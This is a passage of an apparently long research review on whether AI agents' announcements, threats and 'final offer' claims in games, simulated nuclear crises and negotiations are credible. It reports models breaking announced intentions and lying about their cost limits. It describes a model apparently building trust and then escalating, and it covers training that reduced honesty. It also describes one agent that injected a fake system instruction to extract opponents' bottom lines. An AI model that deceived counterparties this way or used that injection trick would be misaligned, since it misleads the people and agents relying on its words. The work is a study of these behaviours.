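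In the volunteer's dilemma, belief can undermine honesty, because an agent that believes four others will volunteer has no reason to do so itself. In the first round, 98 of 100 Llama agents and 60 of 100 Claude agents announced that they would volunteer, but nobody did. All five players in every group received the worst possible payoff, −5.

With experience, agents often changed what they announced more than what they did. In the diner's dilemma, Claude broke every announcement in the first round but only 6% in the second, because it began announcing the expensive dish that it kept ordering. The agents' average trust in each other rose from 1.0 to 2.9, although they were no better off. In the public goods game, GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements in the first round and 5% in the last, while its payoff settled at the level that players get when nobody contributes. Claude, however, became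 more cooperative in that game. In the volunteer's dilemma, GPT-5.2's rate of broken announcements rose from 10% to about 33%.

### Do some models treat announcements as binding?

Shi and colleagues also mixed models within a group. In the diner's dilemma, a single Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents averaged 0.82 a round, compared with 2.37 for the others. Among four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02, compared with 2.62. It did even worse when it spoke last, after hearing everyone else. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten.

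Their explanation is that Llama treats announcements as commitments, so it orders cheaply when the others say they will, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat the same words as cheap talk. If this is right, agents from different developers could misunderstand each other even when no one means to deceive. In the demand game, a listener that believed every tough announcement was binding would always yield, and speakers would soon learn to make more of them.

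The evidence for this is weaker than the payoff gaps suggest. In all-Llama groups, agents ordered the cheap dish after hearing the others announce the expensive one, so Llama may simply prefer the cheap dish in this game. The lone Llama agent's order matched what another agent had announced only 52% to 59% of the time, not much better than a coin toss. When two Llama agents played with three GPT-5.2 agents, the gap reversed, with Llama averaging 4.38 and GPT-5.2 averaging 1.53. A cleaner test would change only the announcement.

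### Messages and steadier play

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, asked whether messages make agents' behavior more consistent from round to round. They used four small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In total, 19,200 pairs of agents played ten rounds each. The four games included the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and Snowdrift, which has the structure of chicken. In half of the pairs, both agents sent a one-sentence message before each choice.

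Agents switched actions between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. The drop was largest for two models, Qwen and Granite, which alternated almost mechanically without messages. In chicken, Qwen agents without messages switched after 99.5% of rounds, and both members of a pair usually stood firm together and then yielded together. With messages, Qwen agents switched after only 12.6% of rounds.

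Agents that could send messages also settled more often on the cooperative action, which in chicken means yielding. Espie found that people also played more cooperatively when both sides could talk. These results give little support to the idea that agents use messages to intimidate each other, although tough talk may be more common in larger models or when only one side can speak.

When Lorè and colleagues replayed Qwen's decisions with the partner's real message, expected switching was 12.9 percentage points lower than with no message. Irrelevant text lowered it by 7.4 points. For Falcon, irrelevant text reduced switching about as much as the real message did. Some of the effect therefore came from having any text at all, so steadier play doesn't show that agents kept or believed the messages.

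The effect of a message also depended on the partner's last move and on the wording of the scenario. For Gemma, a self-interested message led to more expected switching than a cooperative one when the partner had just cooperated, and to much less when the partner had not. Messages made play steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, but less steady in five, all of which described the game as a social or team interaction.

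### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) comes closest to the conflicts that Schelling and Kahn had in mind. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. They chose from 30 options, based on Kahn's ladder of escalation, that ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne gave each option a number from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only the descriptions. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game.

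On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, declared an intended action (its signal) and chose an actual one. Both sides acted at once and saw each other's signals only on the following turn, so a signal couldn't make an opponent back down on the same turn. Signals mattered on later turns because each player could see a record comparing its opponent's recent signals with the opponent's actions.

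| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action roughly matched signal | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| Action was more aggressive than signal | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| Action was less aggressive than signal | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Opponents rated its signals highly credible | 51% | 52% | 21% |
| Opponents rated its signals not credible | 8% | 9% | 21% |
| Opponents rated its resolve highly credible | 46% | 51% | 26% |

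Opponents' ratings broadly followed the record, so the models did not simply believe whatever they read. But these averages can hide how a player behaves when more is at stake. Claude's actions below 200 on the scale, a range that covers conventional war and the first nuclear warnings, matched its signals 84% of the time. Between 200 and 500, its actions exceeded its signals 70% of the time, and above 500 they did so 60% of the time. Payne describes this as a deliberate strategy of building trust when the stakes are low and exploiting it when they are high.

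The scale may explain part of the pattern. An action counts as a match if it is within 50 points of the signal. Near the bottom of the scale, a player could signal military exercises (40), launch a full-scale assault (80) and still be counted as truthful. Between the first use of nuclear weapons (450) and the final warning (950), neighboring options are at least 100 points apart, so a difference of one step counts as a deviation. Sorting turns by the action taken also biases the result, because most of the available signals are milder than an extreme action.

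Being believed did not always help. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually signaled restraint and acted with restraint, and its opponents learned that they could safely escalate. It lost all four of these games against other models. Its position was like that of a speaker in the demand game whose demand is refused because it has shown that it is not committed.

GPT-5.2 won six of eight games with a deadline. Its average action rose from 78 to 200, and opponents rated its resolve highly credible 67% of the time, up from 43%. In one 20-turn game against Gemini, it spent 18 turns building a record of restraint. On turn 18 it signaled a nuclear threat (350) but carried out only a conventional operation (80). On turn 19, Gemini cited this mismatch, predicted an all-out conventional attack and dismissed the nuclear warnings as a bluff. GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of multiple nuclear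 strikes (725), which the simulation's random accident rule escalated to full strategic war (1,000).

GPT-5.2 had also signaled 725 on that turn, so its last signal was true, though Gemini could not have seen it in time. Gemini wrongly assumed that a player who had bluffed before would bluff again. In a 12-turn game, Claude made a similar error when it was close to winning. It interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve, and lost when GPT-5.2 escalated.

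Sobel's theory of credibility describes speakers who build a reputation and then exploit it when the stakes are highest, and these games follow the same pattern. But it isn't clear that GPT-5.2 planned this. The reasoning Payne quotes from turn 19 is about losing territory and running out of time, not about exploiting its reputation. An agent that changes its behavior near a deadline can mislead an opponent who relies on its record, whether or not it means to.

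The scenarios also differed in more than their deadlines. The prompt for the 20-turn game included a warning that defeat would destroy the regime and that "all options must be considered". In another scenario with a deadline, players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the story.

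The models could also make conditional threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of 285 such threats. GPT-5.2 made 241 of them and Claude made 34, with nearly the same success rate, although GPT-5.2 followed through less often. Judging whether the threats had any effect would require knowing how often opponents de-escalated in similar situations without a threat. No model ever chose any of the eight options for conceding, even when it was losing badly, so perhaps no words could have persuaded the models to yield outright.

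Gemini sometimes tried to gain an advantage by seeming mad, and described unpredictability as a strategy on 29% of its turns. It had the lowest credibility ratings and won 4 of its 12 games against other models. Some of this came from the script, which called one of the two leaders unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures.

### Intending to stand firm and being unable to yield

The agents in these four experiments said what they would do, so researchers could check an announcement against the agent's next action. To check an agent's claim that it is already bound to an action, researchers need to know whether it had any other option, and every agent in these games had one.

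GT-HarmBench comes closer, because comparing a model's responses to its two message templates, a stated intention and a binding contract, can show whether the model recognizes that a contract changes the other party's incentives. But the contract message presents the agreement as a fact, so a model is right to give it more weight than a stated intention. That result doesn't show how the model would treat another agent's unproved claim to have signed a contract.

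A direct test could adapt Tingley and Walter's entry-deterrence experiment. Researchers would make a known share of the speaker agents unable to back down, let every speaker say "I am bound", and see when listeners yield. Price negotiations could also serve as a test, because an agent can have a real limit that its counterpart can't see.

The announcement experiments suggest how free speakers might behave in such a test. If GPT-5.2 agents falsely claimed to be committed as often as they broke their announcements in the diner's dilemma, only about 3% of free speakers would be honest. With one speaker in ten bound, hearing the claim would raise a listener's estimate of the chance that the speaker is bound from 10% to 10.3%. This assumes that models make false statements about the present as readily as they break announcements, which may be wrong if their training discourages false statements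 more than broken announcements.

Any such figure would also depend on the prompt and the model. Shi and colleagues told agents in both studies to maximize their own payoff, and an agent told to be honest might act differently. A model can also give different answers to the same prompt. In the study with assigned announcements, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer all five times in 93% of scenarios, but Qwen3-30B did so in only 22%. Developers have since released newer models, and a listener who relied on these results would be judging a newer model by how older ones behaved.

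## How language-model negotiators use and answer final-offer claims

Some offers are final because the rules end the talks after them, so a listener who refuses gets nothing, even if the speaker would like to offer a better price. But a speaker can also call an offer final when there is still time to make another, and a listener who refuses that offer may well get a better price.

Researchers who label negotiation transcripts make a similar distinction. Under the coding rules in *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), a message is a threat only if the speaker says it will itself make things worse for an opponent who doesn't change, so a description of what the bargaining mechanism will impose if talks fail doesn't count.

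### Offers that the rules make final

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents two, four or six messages to agree on the price of one item. The last message could only accept or reject, so the agent that spoke first could make the last offer. Without a deal, both sides got nothing. Both agents could see how many messages remained, so neither had to claim that an offer was final.

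A negotiation limited to two messages consists of a single final offer and the reply. When GPT-5.1 agents knew both the seller's cost and the buyer's value ("full information"), sellers took 97.3% of the gains in deals where they made the offer and 0.4% where the buyer made it. When the agents knew only that some profitable price existed ("coarse information"), those shares were 68.8% and 27.4%. GPT-5.1 will evidently accept a deal that gives it almost nothing when the rules allow no better offer, unlike the people who reject insulting offers in ultimatum games.

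In theory, the agent with the last offer can refuse everything before it and then demand nearly all the gains, however many messages are exchanged. Grok 4.7 came close to doing so. With six messages and full information, its sellers took 98.7% of the gains when they spoke first and 17.4% when they didn't. By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 split the gains much more evenly when there were more messages. On a scale from 0 (one side gets everything) to 1 (an even split), its full-information deals averaged 0.24 with two messages and 0.92 with six.

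GPT-5.1 often asked for more in its last offer than it had before. The table covers six-message negotiations between two GPT-5.1 agents and between GPT-5.1 and three other models.

| | Full information | Coarse information |
|---|---|---|
| Same-model talks that reached a last offer | 17 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Last offers that raised GPT-5.1's demand | 13 of 17 | 2 of 5 |
| Mixed talks that reached a last offer from GPT-5.1 | 70 of 90 | 49 of 90 |
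| Last offers that raised GPT-5.1's demand | 53 of 70 | 19 of 49 |

A listener who turns down an offer hoping for a better one may therefore get a worse one if the other side makes the last offer. But the table doesn't show that the deadline caused the higher demands. Erdogan and colleagues point out that the information available to the agents also affected which talks were still unresolved by then, and the coarse same-model figure is based on five cases.

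### Offers that models only call final

Published studies give examples of language models calling an offer final, but they don't report how often models do this, how often the models then improve the offer, or how often the other side gives way first. A listener would want these counts to judge such a claim. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) lists the take-it-or-leave-it ultimatum among the tactics models use, but its category includes both calling an offer final and threatening to stop cooperating. Those are different claims, since a speaker can make the threat without saying that it has no choice.

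The closest evidence concerns false statements about private limits. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), five models bargained with copies of themselves over groceries for up to six rounds. In each round, buyer and seller simultaneously submitted a price and a message. They traded at the midpoint once the buyer's bid was at least the seller's ask. GPT-5.2, one of the five, also served as the judge, with access to both limits, and rated honesty and credulity from 0 to 4.

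When only one side knew the other's limit, the informed side's honesty scores averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading without technically lying. The uninformed side's credulity scores averaged between 2.2 and 2.7, where 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means trusting them without pushing back. When neither side knew the other's limit, as in most real haggling, credulity was mostly below 2.

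The credulous side usually got the better deal. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, buyers who didn't know the seller's limit got 70% of the gains, and the sellers who knew both limits got 29%. Standard theory predicts the reverse. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest this happened because uninformed agents opened with more extreme prices and informed agents moved toward them. A high credulity score here did not mean that misleading talk had cost the listener money.

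In one negotiation over a loaf of bread, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller whose true limit was $1.32 wrote "I can't go below $2.30", and the loaf sold for $2.30. The price was the midpoint of two simultaneous offers, and the seller had asked for $2.30, so the buyer must have bid $2.30 too, before it could read the claim. The claim therefore could not have influenced the bid, though earlier messages may have, including one suggesting that $1.50 barely covered the seller's costs.

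In a negotiation over salt between two GPT-5.2 agents, the buyer abandoned its ultimatum. It offered $0.90 and said that otherwise it would buy from the market, where its price was actually $1.45. In the next round it bid $1.20. The seller cut its price from $1.35 to $0.95 in the same round, so they traded at $1.075. The seller had reason to doubt the ultimatum, because its instructions put the buyer's limit somewhere between $1.20 and $1.80. It may have cut its price because of the ultimatum or because it was going to anyway, and we can't tell which from a single conversation.

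Models also don't always exploit what the other side truthfully reveals. In one negotiation over bananas, the buyer had just bid $1.40 when the GPT-5.2 seller truthfully admitted that its minimum was $1.20. The buyer then raised its bid to $1.55.

### Training agents to bargain harder

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it for its share of the gains. Training it as a buyer lowered the average price by about 45% of the available gains and lowered its honesty score by about 0.35. Training it as a seller raised the price by 35% or 47% of those gains, depending on the training method, and lowered honesty by 0.44 or 0.72. These figures are for the condition each model trained in, where it knew both sides' limits and its opponent did not.

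The more aggressive seller charged an average price above what the item was worth to the untrained buyer, so the buyer lost money. But training also cut that seller's deal rate by 28 percentage points, compared with 13 for the milder seller. The milder seller's profit rose more, by 31% of the available gains compared with 18%, because the aggressive seller's higher prices didn't make up for the sales it lost.

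A single model trained to play both roles against itself favored sellers rather than settling on an even split, and it closed fewer deals. When this model played the seller or both roles and at least one side lacked information, total gains fell by 4% to 14% of the available amount.

It is less clear that training taught the models to make false claims. In one pair of examples, the trained and untrained sellers both wrote bland messages about finding a fair price, but the judge gave the untrained seller 2 for honesty and the trained one 0. The main difference was that the trained seller asked $7.00 for an item worth $6.17 to the buyer. The honesty score may therefore partly measure overpricing, and a listener who watched only for suspicious wording would miss the change.

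### Holding firm with numbers

A model can show firmness through its prices without claiming anything about what it can do. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), the best sellers opened far above their cost and lowered their prices gradually, while buyers who conceded quickly lost much of the gains. Some models hold their price much more firmly than others. On a rigidity index in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), people scored between 0.60 and 0.65 when they could exchange only prices. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.04, while GPT-4o-mini scored 0.71 as a seller.

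Opening numbers also seem to influence models more than information about the other side does. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), a Salesforce study by Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, had agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, warranty and color. Agents given a ranked list of the other side's priorities described those priorities accurately in their reasoning. But when only the seller had this list, the seller did worse than with no list and the buyer did better. Sellers tended to give buyers the terms they wanted without asking for enough in return.

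The final price followed the first price proposed much more closely than how much either side cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues also required agents to state what they would give and what they wanted back before each offer. This made individual offers look more strategic but did not make the final deals more efficient. Among agents who knew each other's priorities, the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%.

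Seeing a price may be enough to move a buyer, which complicates any test of a final-offer claim. A buyer that reads "I can't go below $2.30" may move toward $2.30 because it believes the seller is bound, or only because it has seen the number.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports 9,840 negotiations in a supply-chain game between agents from three developers. A buyer who knew the likely demand for a product bargained over quantity and payment with a seller who didn't. The agents agreed in 98.9% of cases, after an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. They typically turned down about two offers before accepting one, so refusing an offer rarely ended the talks. Refusal therefore looks fairly safe, though the agreement rate doesn't show which side conceded.

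Some concessions were plain mistakes. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. A weak model that gives in to a final offer may have misjudged the price rather than believed the claim.

Language affected how agents divided the gains. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3% for GPT-5-mini, while the split shifted toward sellers for two of Google's Gemini models. This comparison removed all the words at once, so it can't show which ones mattered. The largest influence on the split was how much each side lost from delay, which accounted for 90% of the variation the experiment produced. Both agents knew these losses from their instructions, so neither had to rely on the other's claims about them.

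### Walking away, and trading for real people

Agents in most of these experiments nearly always reached a deal, so a tough speaker risked little. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which the risk was greater. Its 253 participants wrote instructions for negotiating agents that were explicitly allowed to walk away. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini and played about 120,000 negotiations.

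Vaccaro and colleagues scored each set of instructions for warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached more deals but got less from each one. Dominant agents got more from each deal, and dominance didn't significantly change how often they reached one. Dominant agents also hedged less, which may make a stated limit sound firmer, but the scores measure overall negotiating style rather than any particular claim.

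Extreme toughness did worse. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes the later, larger version of the study, with over 180,000 negotiations. One agent, "The Art of the Deal", was told to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents often walked away from it, so it struggled to gain much. As in bargaining models where a tough claim can drive the listener away, the tactic hurt the agent only because its listeners had other options or were willing to leave with nothing.

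Another agent avoided having to judge claims by tricking its opponents into revealing their limits. It sent what looked like a system instruction asking for three offers, from the opening offer to the "best and final". The message said that the agent would not see the answers. An opponent that complied could no longer bluff about its final offer. The agent that used this trick was among the best at claiming value.

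Agents have also traded real goods. In Project Deal, which Erdogan and colleagues describe, about seventy Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell for them for a week in December 2025. The employees told the agents what they wanted, what prices they hoped for and how to negotiate, then did not intervene. The agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total, and Liang and Xu note that more capable agents got better prices. Researchers could compare agents' claims in a market like this with their owners' instructions to measure how often agents misstate their limits.

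### A false cost claim, step by step

One exchange from Erdogan and colleagues' experiment contains both a false claim about cost and an offer that the rules made final. A GPT-5.1 buyer valued an item at 26.6, and the item cost a Claude Sonnet 5 seller 22.4. Each was told only its own number and that costs and values were equally likely to fall anywhere between 20 and 100. They had six messages.

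The buyer opened at 23.3. The seller said its cost was higher than that and asked for 45. The buyer offered 25. The seller said 25 was also below its cost and asked for 34, which it called a "final reasonable middle ground". In its private explanation, the seller wrote that 25 would give it a profit of 2.6, but that it should push for more. The buyer concluded that the seller's cost was probably somewhat above 25, and wrote, "The very best I can do is 26." The seller rejected 26, again saying it was below its cost, so both got nothing.

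The seller's statement gave the buyer little reason to raise its offer, even though there was already a 94% chance that the seller's cost was above 25. The buyer could profitably trade only with a seller whose cost was below 26.6, and about three-quarters of those sellers have costs below 25. All of them would like a higher offer, and sellers with higher costs lose nothing by making the same claim.

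Suppose the buyer had ignored the cost claims and assumed that the seller would accept any profitable last offer. A price *P* between 20 and 26.6 would then be accepted with probability (*P* − 20)/80 and, if accepted, earn the buyer 26.6 − *P*. The best price would be the midpoint, 23.3, which was the buyer's opening offer. If the buyer believed that the cost was above 25, the best price would be 25.8, close to the 26 it actually offered.

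The seller's refusal of 25 was somewhat better evidence than its words, because refusing meant giving up a certain sale. But the seller gave up little if it expected the buyer's next offer to be at least as high, which it was.

By then no further offer was possible, so it no longer mattered that the buyer could have paid 0.6 more than the 26 it claimed was its best price. Accepting would have given the seller 3.6, compared with 0.9 at a price of 23.3. If the lie did raise the buyer's offer, the seller lost the benefit by rejecting the offer.

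The seller may have made a mistake. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept loss-making offers in 8 of 90 negotiations where agents knew only their own limits. Erdogan and colleagues caution that the example doesn't show that the false claim persuaded the buyer or that the seller meant to deceive.

### The experiment that would isolate the claim

No study has yet isolated how calling an offer final affects a language-model listener. To do so, researchers would have to keep the prices the same and change only the wording.

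Two benchmarks have much of what is needed to test responses to final-offer claims. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents against a scripted opponent whose tone never affects the price it offers in that round. The strongest models closed nearly every available deal but differed in how much they gained. A hardball version of the opponent changes both the bargaining behavior and the language, so the benchmark can't separate their effects.

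*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) changes only the opponent's wording in some of its tests. Language that conveyed urgency or authority barely affected how often 17 models breached the limits on what they could do or disclose for their users. Lowball offers and stonewalling reduced the agents' success rate within those limits by 7 and 9 percentage points, respectively. This suggests that agents may respond more to an opponent's actions than to its tone, but the wording result concerns breaches rather than concessions, and an opponent that conveys urgency isn't necessarily claiming that it can't move.

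A direct test could use a scripted seller that always makes the same offer at the same point and adds one of five messages at random.

| What accompanies the offer | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| The price alone | How often listeners accept anyway |
| An irrelevant sentence of similar length | The effect of having any text |
| "This is my final offer" | The effect of announcing firmness |
| "My owner has locked this price and I cannot change it" | The effect of a commitment claim |
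| A notice from the platform that no more offers are possible | The effect of an offer that really is last |

Unless the platform had issued its notice, the seller would lower its price after a refusal in a fixed share of negotiations, whatever the message. Listeners would know that share and that every kind of seller sends the same messages. With the demand game's payoffs, a listener should then refuse when one seller in ten is bound and yield when six in ten are, whether or not the seller claims to be committed. If listeners yielded more often after the claim than after the price alone, the difference would be the claim's effect.

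Researchers would need about 350 negotiations per message to detect a rise in acceptance from 30% to 40%. Miceli-Barone and colleagues spent roughly $1,000 on 1,280 negotiations with commercial models, including the judge's ratings, so one round of this experiment might cost about $1,400.

In a second stage, models would write their own messages as sellers, and some of them would be unable to lower the price. Researchers could then count how often each kind of seller calls an offer final, how often sellers who can lower the price do so after a refusal, and how often buyers give in before finding out whether the seller could go lower.

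## Which sources of credibility remain when the speaker is an AI agent

Code that blocks any sale below $16,000 can hold an AI seller to that minimum even when a human who had sworn to it might change their mind. True commitments may therefore be more common among AI agents than among people. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, argues that such agents could serve as commitment devices, which would make both cooperation and extortion easier.

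If so, listeners should start from a higher *p*, which makes bluffing more profitable. For example, if half of free speakers won't lie, a bluff fails at *p* = 0.1 but succeeds at *p* = 0.4.

Some evidence suggests that people take automated threats more seriously. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, asked 800 British adults to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened to use a nuclear weapon if NATO responded with missiles or strike aircraft. Some read that Vladimir Putin would make the final decision to launch, and others read that a computer would. The second group thought a nuclear strike 12.3 percentage points more likely, and 20% of them strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 10.9% of the first group. Two further experiments, one with 117 members of Parliament, gave less consistent support. All respondents read that British and American intelligence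 had confirmed Putin's order, so the results concern proven commitments rather than bare claims.

### When the agent is bound but its owner is not

For the later experiments, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the statement that a computer would have the final say, because designers may well build in an override. The same doubt applies to commercial agents. A purchasing agent may truthfully say that it cannot pay more than $16,000, even though its owner could raise that limit in a minute.

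Let *b* be the listener's belief that the agent is bound, and *o* the chance that the owner would respond to a refusal by letting the agent back down. In the demand game, the listener should yield only if

*b*(1 − *o*) > 1/2.

If *b* is 0.8 and *o* is 0.4, the left side is 0.48, so the listener should refuse. If *o* is above 1/2, the listener should refuse even when it is certain the agent is bound.

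An owner gains by stepping in, since backing down is worth 2 and conflict is worth 0. The owner will therefore step in unless doing so is impossible, too late or too much trouble. A small deal may take about as long to review as a large one, so an agent's limits should be more believable in small deals. An owner who loses $20 worth of time on each review will step in to save $2,000 but not to save $10.

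*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand over control to AI agents. The ability to intervene helps only if someone uses it. In 2003, during the Iraq war, an automated American missile-defense system shot down a British plane, killing both people aboard. The operators had a minute to stop it but trusted the system.

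A listener can ask the agent to refer an offer to its owner. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* sets one limit on what the agent may accept alone and another on what it may accept after asking its owner. In 30% of situations the simulated owner tightens the limits partway through, so a truthful statement of them can go out of date. Liang and Xu suggest that a cap on the number of rounds, or software that blocks unprofitable deals, could act as a commitment device, but they haven't tested this. Either would bind more firmly than a written instruction, which a language model may fail to follow.

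### Honesty that a deployer can remove

A developer can train a model not to lie, but whoever deploys it may be able to retrain it or instruct it differently. At *p* = 0.1, a listener should yield only if at least eight in nine free speakers are honest. Suppose a developer releases a perfectly honest model, and one in eight of the deployers whose agents are free undoes the training. Of every 100 speakers, 90 are free, and about 11 of those would then lie, so the listener should refuse everyone. The deployers who expect to gain most from lying are the most likely to tamper with the model. Other deployers can leave the model alone and give it a false limit to pass on.

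The listener often doesn't know which model it faces or what instructions that model has, and a deployer can claim to run one agent while running another. Even knowing the model might not help much, because Shi and colleagues found that the same model could keep all of its announcements in one game and break most of them in another. A listener would need evidence of how the model behaved in similar negotiations under similar instructions.

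### Cheap names

A reputation for truthful claims requires a lasting identity. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a large population in which strangers meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma and everyone can see the past behavior of each name. If names are permanent, people can punish cheats and cooperate almost all the time. If new names are free, a cheat can return as a newcomer, so established players have to treat all newcomers badly for a while.

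Friedman and Resnick proved that when players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does significantly better than one in which established players mistreat newcomers. If players stay for ten rounds on average, this mistreatment eliminates about 5% of the gains from full cooperation.

In the repeated demand game with *p* = 0.1, a speaker gains 0.3 a round from being believed. If listeners discover every lie, they could deter lying by ignoring claims from any name in its first four rounds. A patient speaker who lied and started again under a new name would then lose 1.2, more than the 1 it gains from the lie. Honest newcomers would lose the same 1.2. If listeners discover only one lie in ten, this probation has to last 34 rounds. Software may also weaken the deterrent, since an operator can put many accounts through probation at once and keep the spares for later.

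Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, measured how well reputation works in ERC-8004, a system of public registries where anyone can list or review an AI agent. The system runs on several blockchains (shared public ledgers), and the data cover its launch in early 2026 through May 13.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
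| Agents with a valid file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid reviews after removing the fakes | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of pushing a score past 90 out of 100 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The researchers flagged reviewers whose accounts got their first money from a common source. That doesn't prove coordination, but the largest groups also reused the same scores and labels. At least 98.7% of reviews on each blockchain included no evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task. The system stops owners from reviewing their own agents, but an owner can avoid this by opening another account. *AgentValve* (2026) warns that a buyer that lets such a score decide its payments has no limit on what it could lose.

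### Tying a record to an owner or a model

Friedman and Resnick proposed that a trusted intermediary give each person one certified name per community, using cryptography so that even the intermediary wouldn't know which name belonged to whom. Anyone without a certified name would look untrustworthy. This scheme is harder to apply to software. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that systems for proving personhood rely on bodies or social ties, and that no current standard guarantees that two agents are distinct.

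Recent proposals tie agents to their owners. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends linking every agent to a verified person or organization, so that others can see when several agents have the same owner. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes combining cryptographic keys and legal liability with "fingerprints" of an agent's algorithm and behavior. For judging commitment claims, the owner's record is more useful than the agent's, because the owner decides whether to override the agent.

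A deposit could replace some of the missing reputation. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can profit from its reputation by cheating once and then start again from a worse position. A better reputation brings in more business, so the agent has more to lose by cheating but also more to steal. Deposits that the agent forfeits for misconduct reduce the temptation, but they also make honest work more expensive. In the demand game, if one lie in ten is discovered, the deposit has to be at least 10 to deter a lie that gains 1.

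Shared models could have the opposite effect to names that are easy to replace. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* predicts that many agents will run on a few underlying models, so listeners could keep one record for each model. If a lie by one deployment made listeners stop believing 1,000 others, the 1,000 would lose 300 in total every round. The deployer who lied would gain 1 and bear almost none of that loss, so the developer would have a much stronger reason than the deployer to prevent lies. This argument assumes that listeners can confirm which model they face and that its honesty doesn't vary too much with its instructions.

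### Inspecting an agent or running a copy

An owner can show a listener the agent's code, instructions and logs, but the listener also needs to know that the same code is running now. Cryptographic methods could in principle prove that a particular model produced a particular output. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reported in 2025 that letting agents read each other's code had no practical applications yet.

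A listener could also test an AI agent in a way that is impossible with people, by running a copy of it, refusing the copy's demand and seeing whether it backs down. This would expose a bluff without risking a conflict. The test would work only if the copy matched the real agent and couldn't tell that it was being tested, and even then it wouldn't show what the agent's owner would do.

Partial certification may be worth little. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) studies promises instead of threats. A borrower offers an interest rate, and if the borrower doesn't repay, a court gives their property to the lender. A borrower with property worth 0.75 can credibly offer 50% interest and gains 0.25. One with property worth 0.3125 can credibly offer only 25% and gains 0.1875. If lenders can't see the property, both borrowers gain 0.1875, no matter how rare borrowers with less property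 are.

Li's result assumes that lenders interpret unexpected offers in a standard way, and it implies that disclosure helps only if it rules out the weakest kind of borrower. If the same holds for AI agents' promises, a certificate that covers both permanent locks and locks the owner can open would be worth no more than one that covers only the second kind.

### Ignoring every unproved claim

A listener could adopt a policy of refusing every speaker who offers no proof. At *p* = 0.1 this is already the best response in the demand game, but at *p* = 0.6 it lowers the listener's average from 1 to 0.8 if speakers don't change their behavior.

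They might change it, though, if they bound themselves to win concessions. Suppose 40 of the 60 bound speakers did so and would have stayed free if they had known about the policy. Only 20 speakers in 100 would then be bound, and refusing everyone would give the listener an average of 1.6. The policy benefits the listener if it deters more than ten of the 60. The policy is far more dangerous when conflict leaves each side with −98. If one speaker in 20 remained bound, refusing everyone would then give the listener an average of −3, compared with 1 for yielding.

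A listener who says "We ignore all such claims" is also making a commitment claim, and one who would really yield has every reason to make it. A software listener could make the claim true by filtering commitment claims out of messages before the negotiating agent reads them, though the filter would have to let real proof of commitment through. Speakers would also need to know about the filter in advance, or they would bind themselves anyway and end up in conflict.

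Claims of commitment become even less useful when many agents make them at once. If ten sellers all say their prices are locked, the buyer can only compare the prices. If the sellers run on the same model with similar instructions, their matching claims are hardly independent evidence.

When both sides can really bind themselves, both may do so and crash. Suppose two agents in the earlier game of chicken must each decide whether to bind themselves before hearing from the other. If neither does, they get 2 each. If only one does, it gets 3 and the other gets 1. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each binds itself half the time. They crash in a quarter of encounters and average 1.5 each, so both would be better off if neither could commit. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls this kind of competition a "commitment race".

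### Surrogate goals

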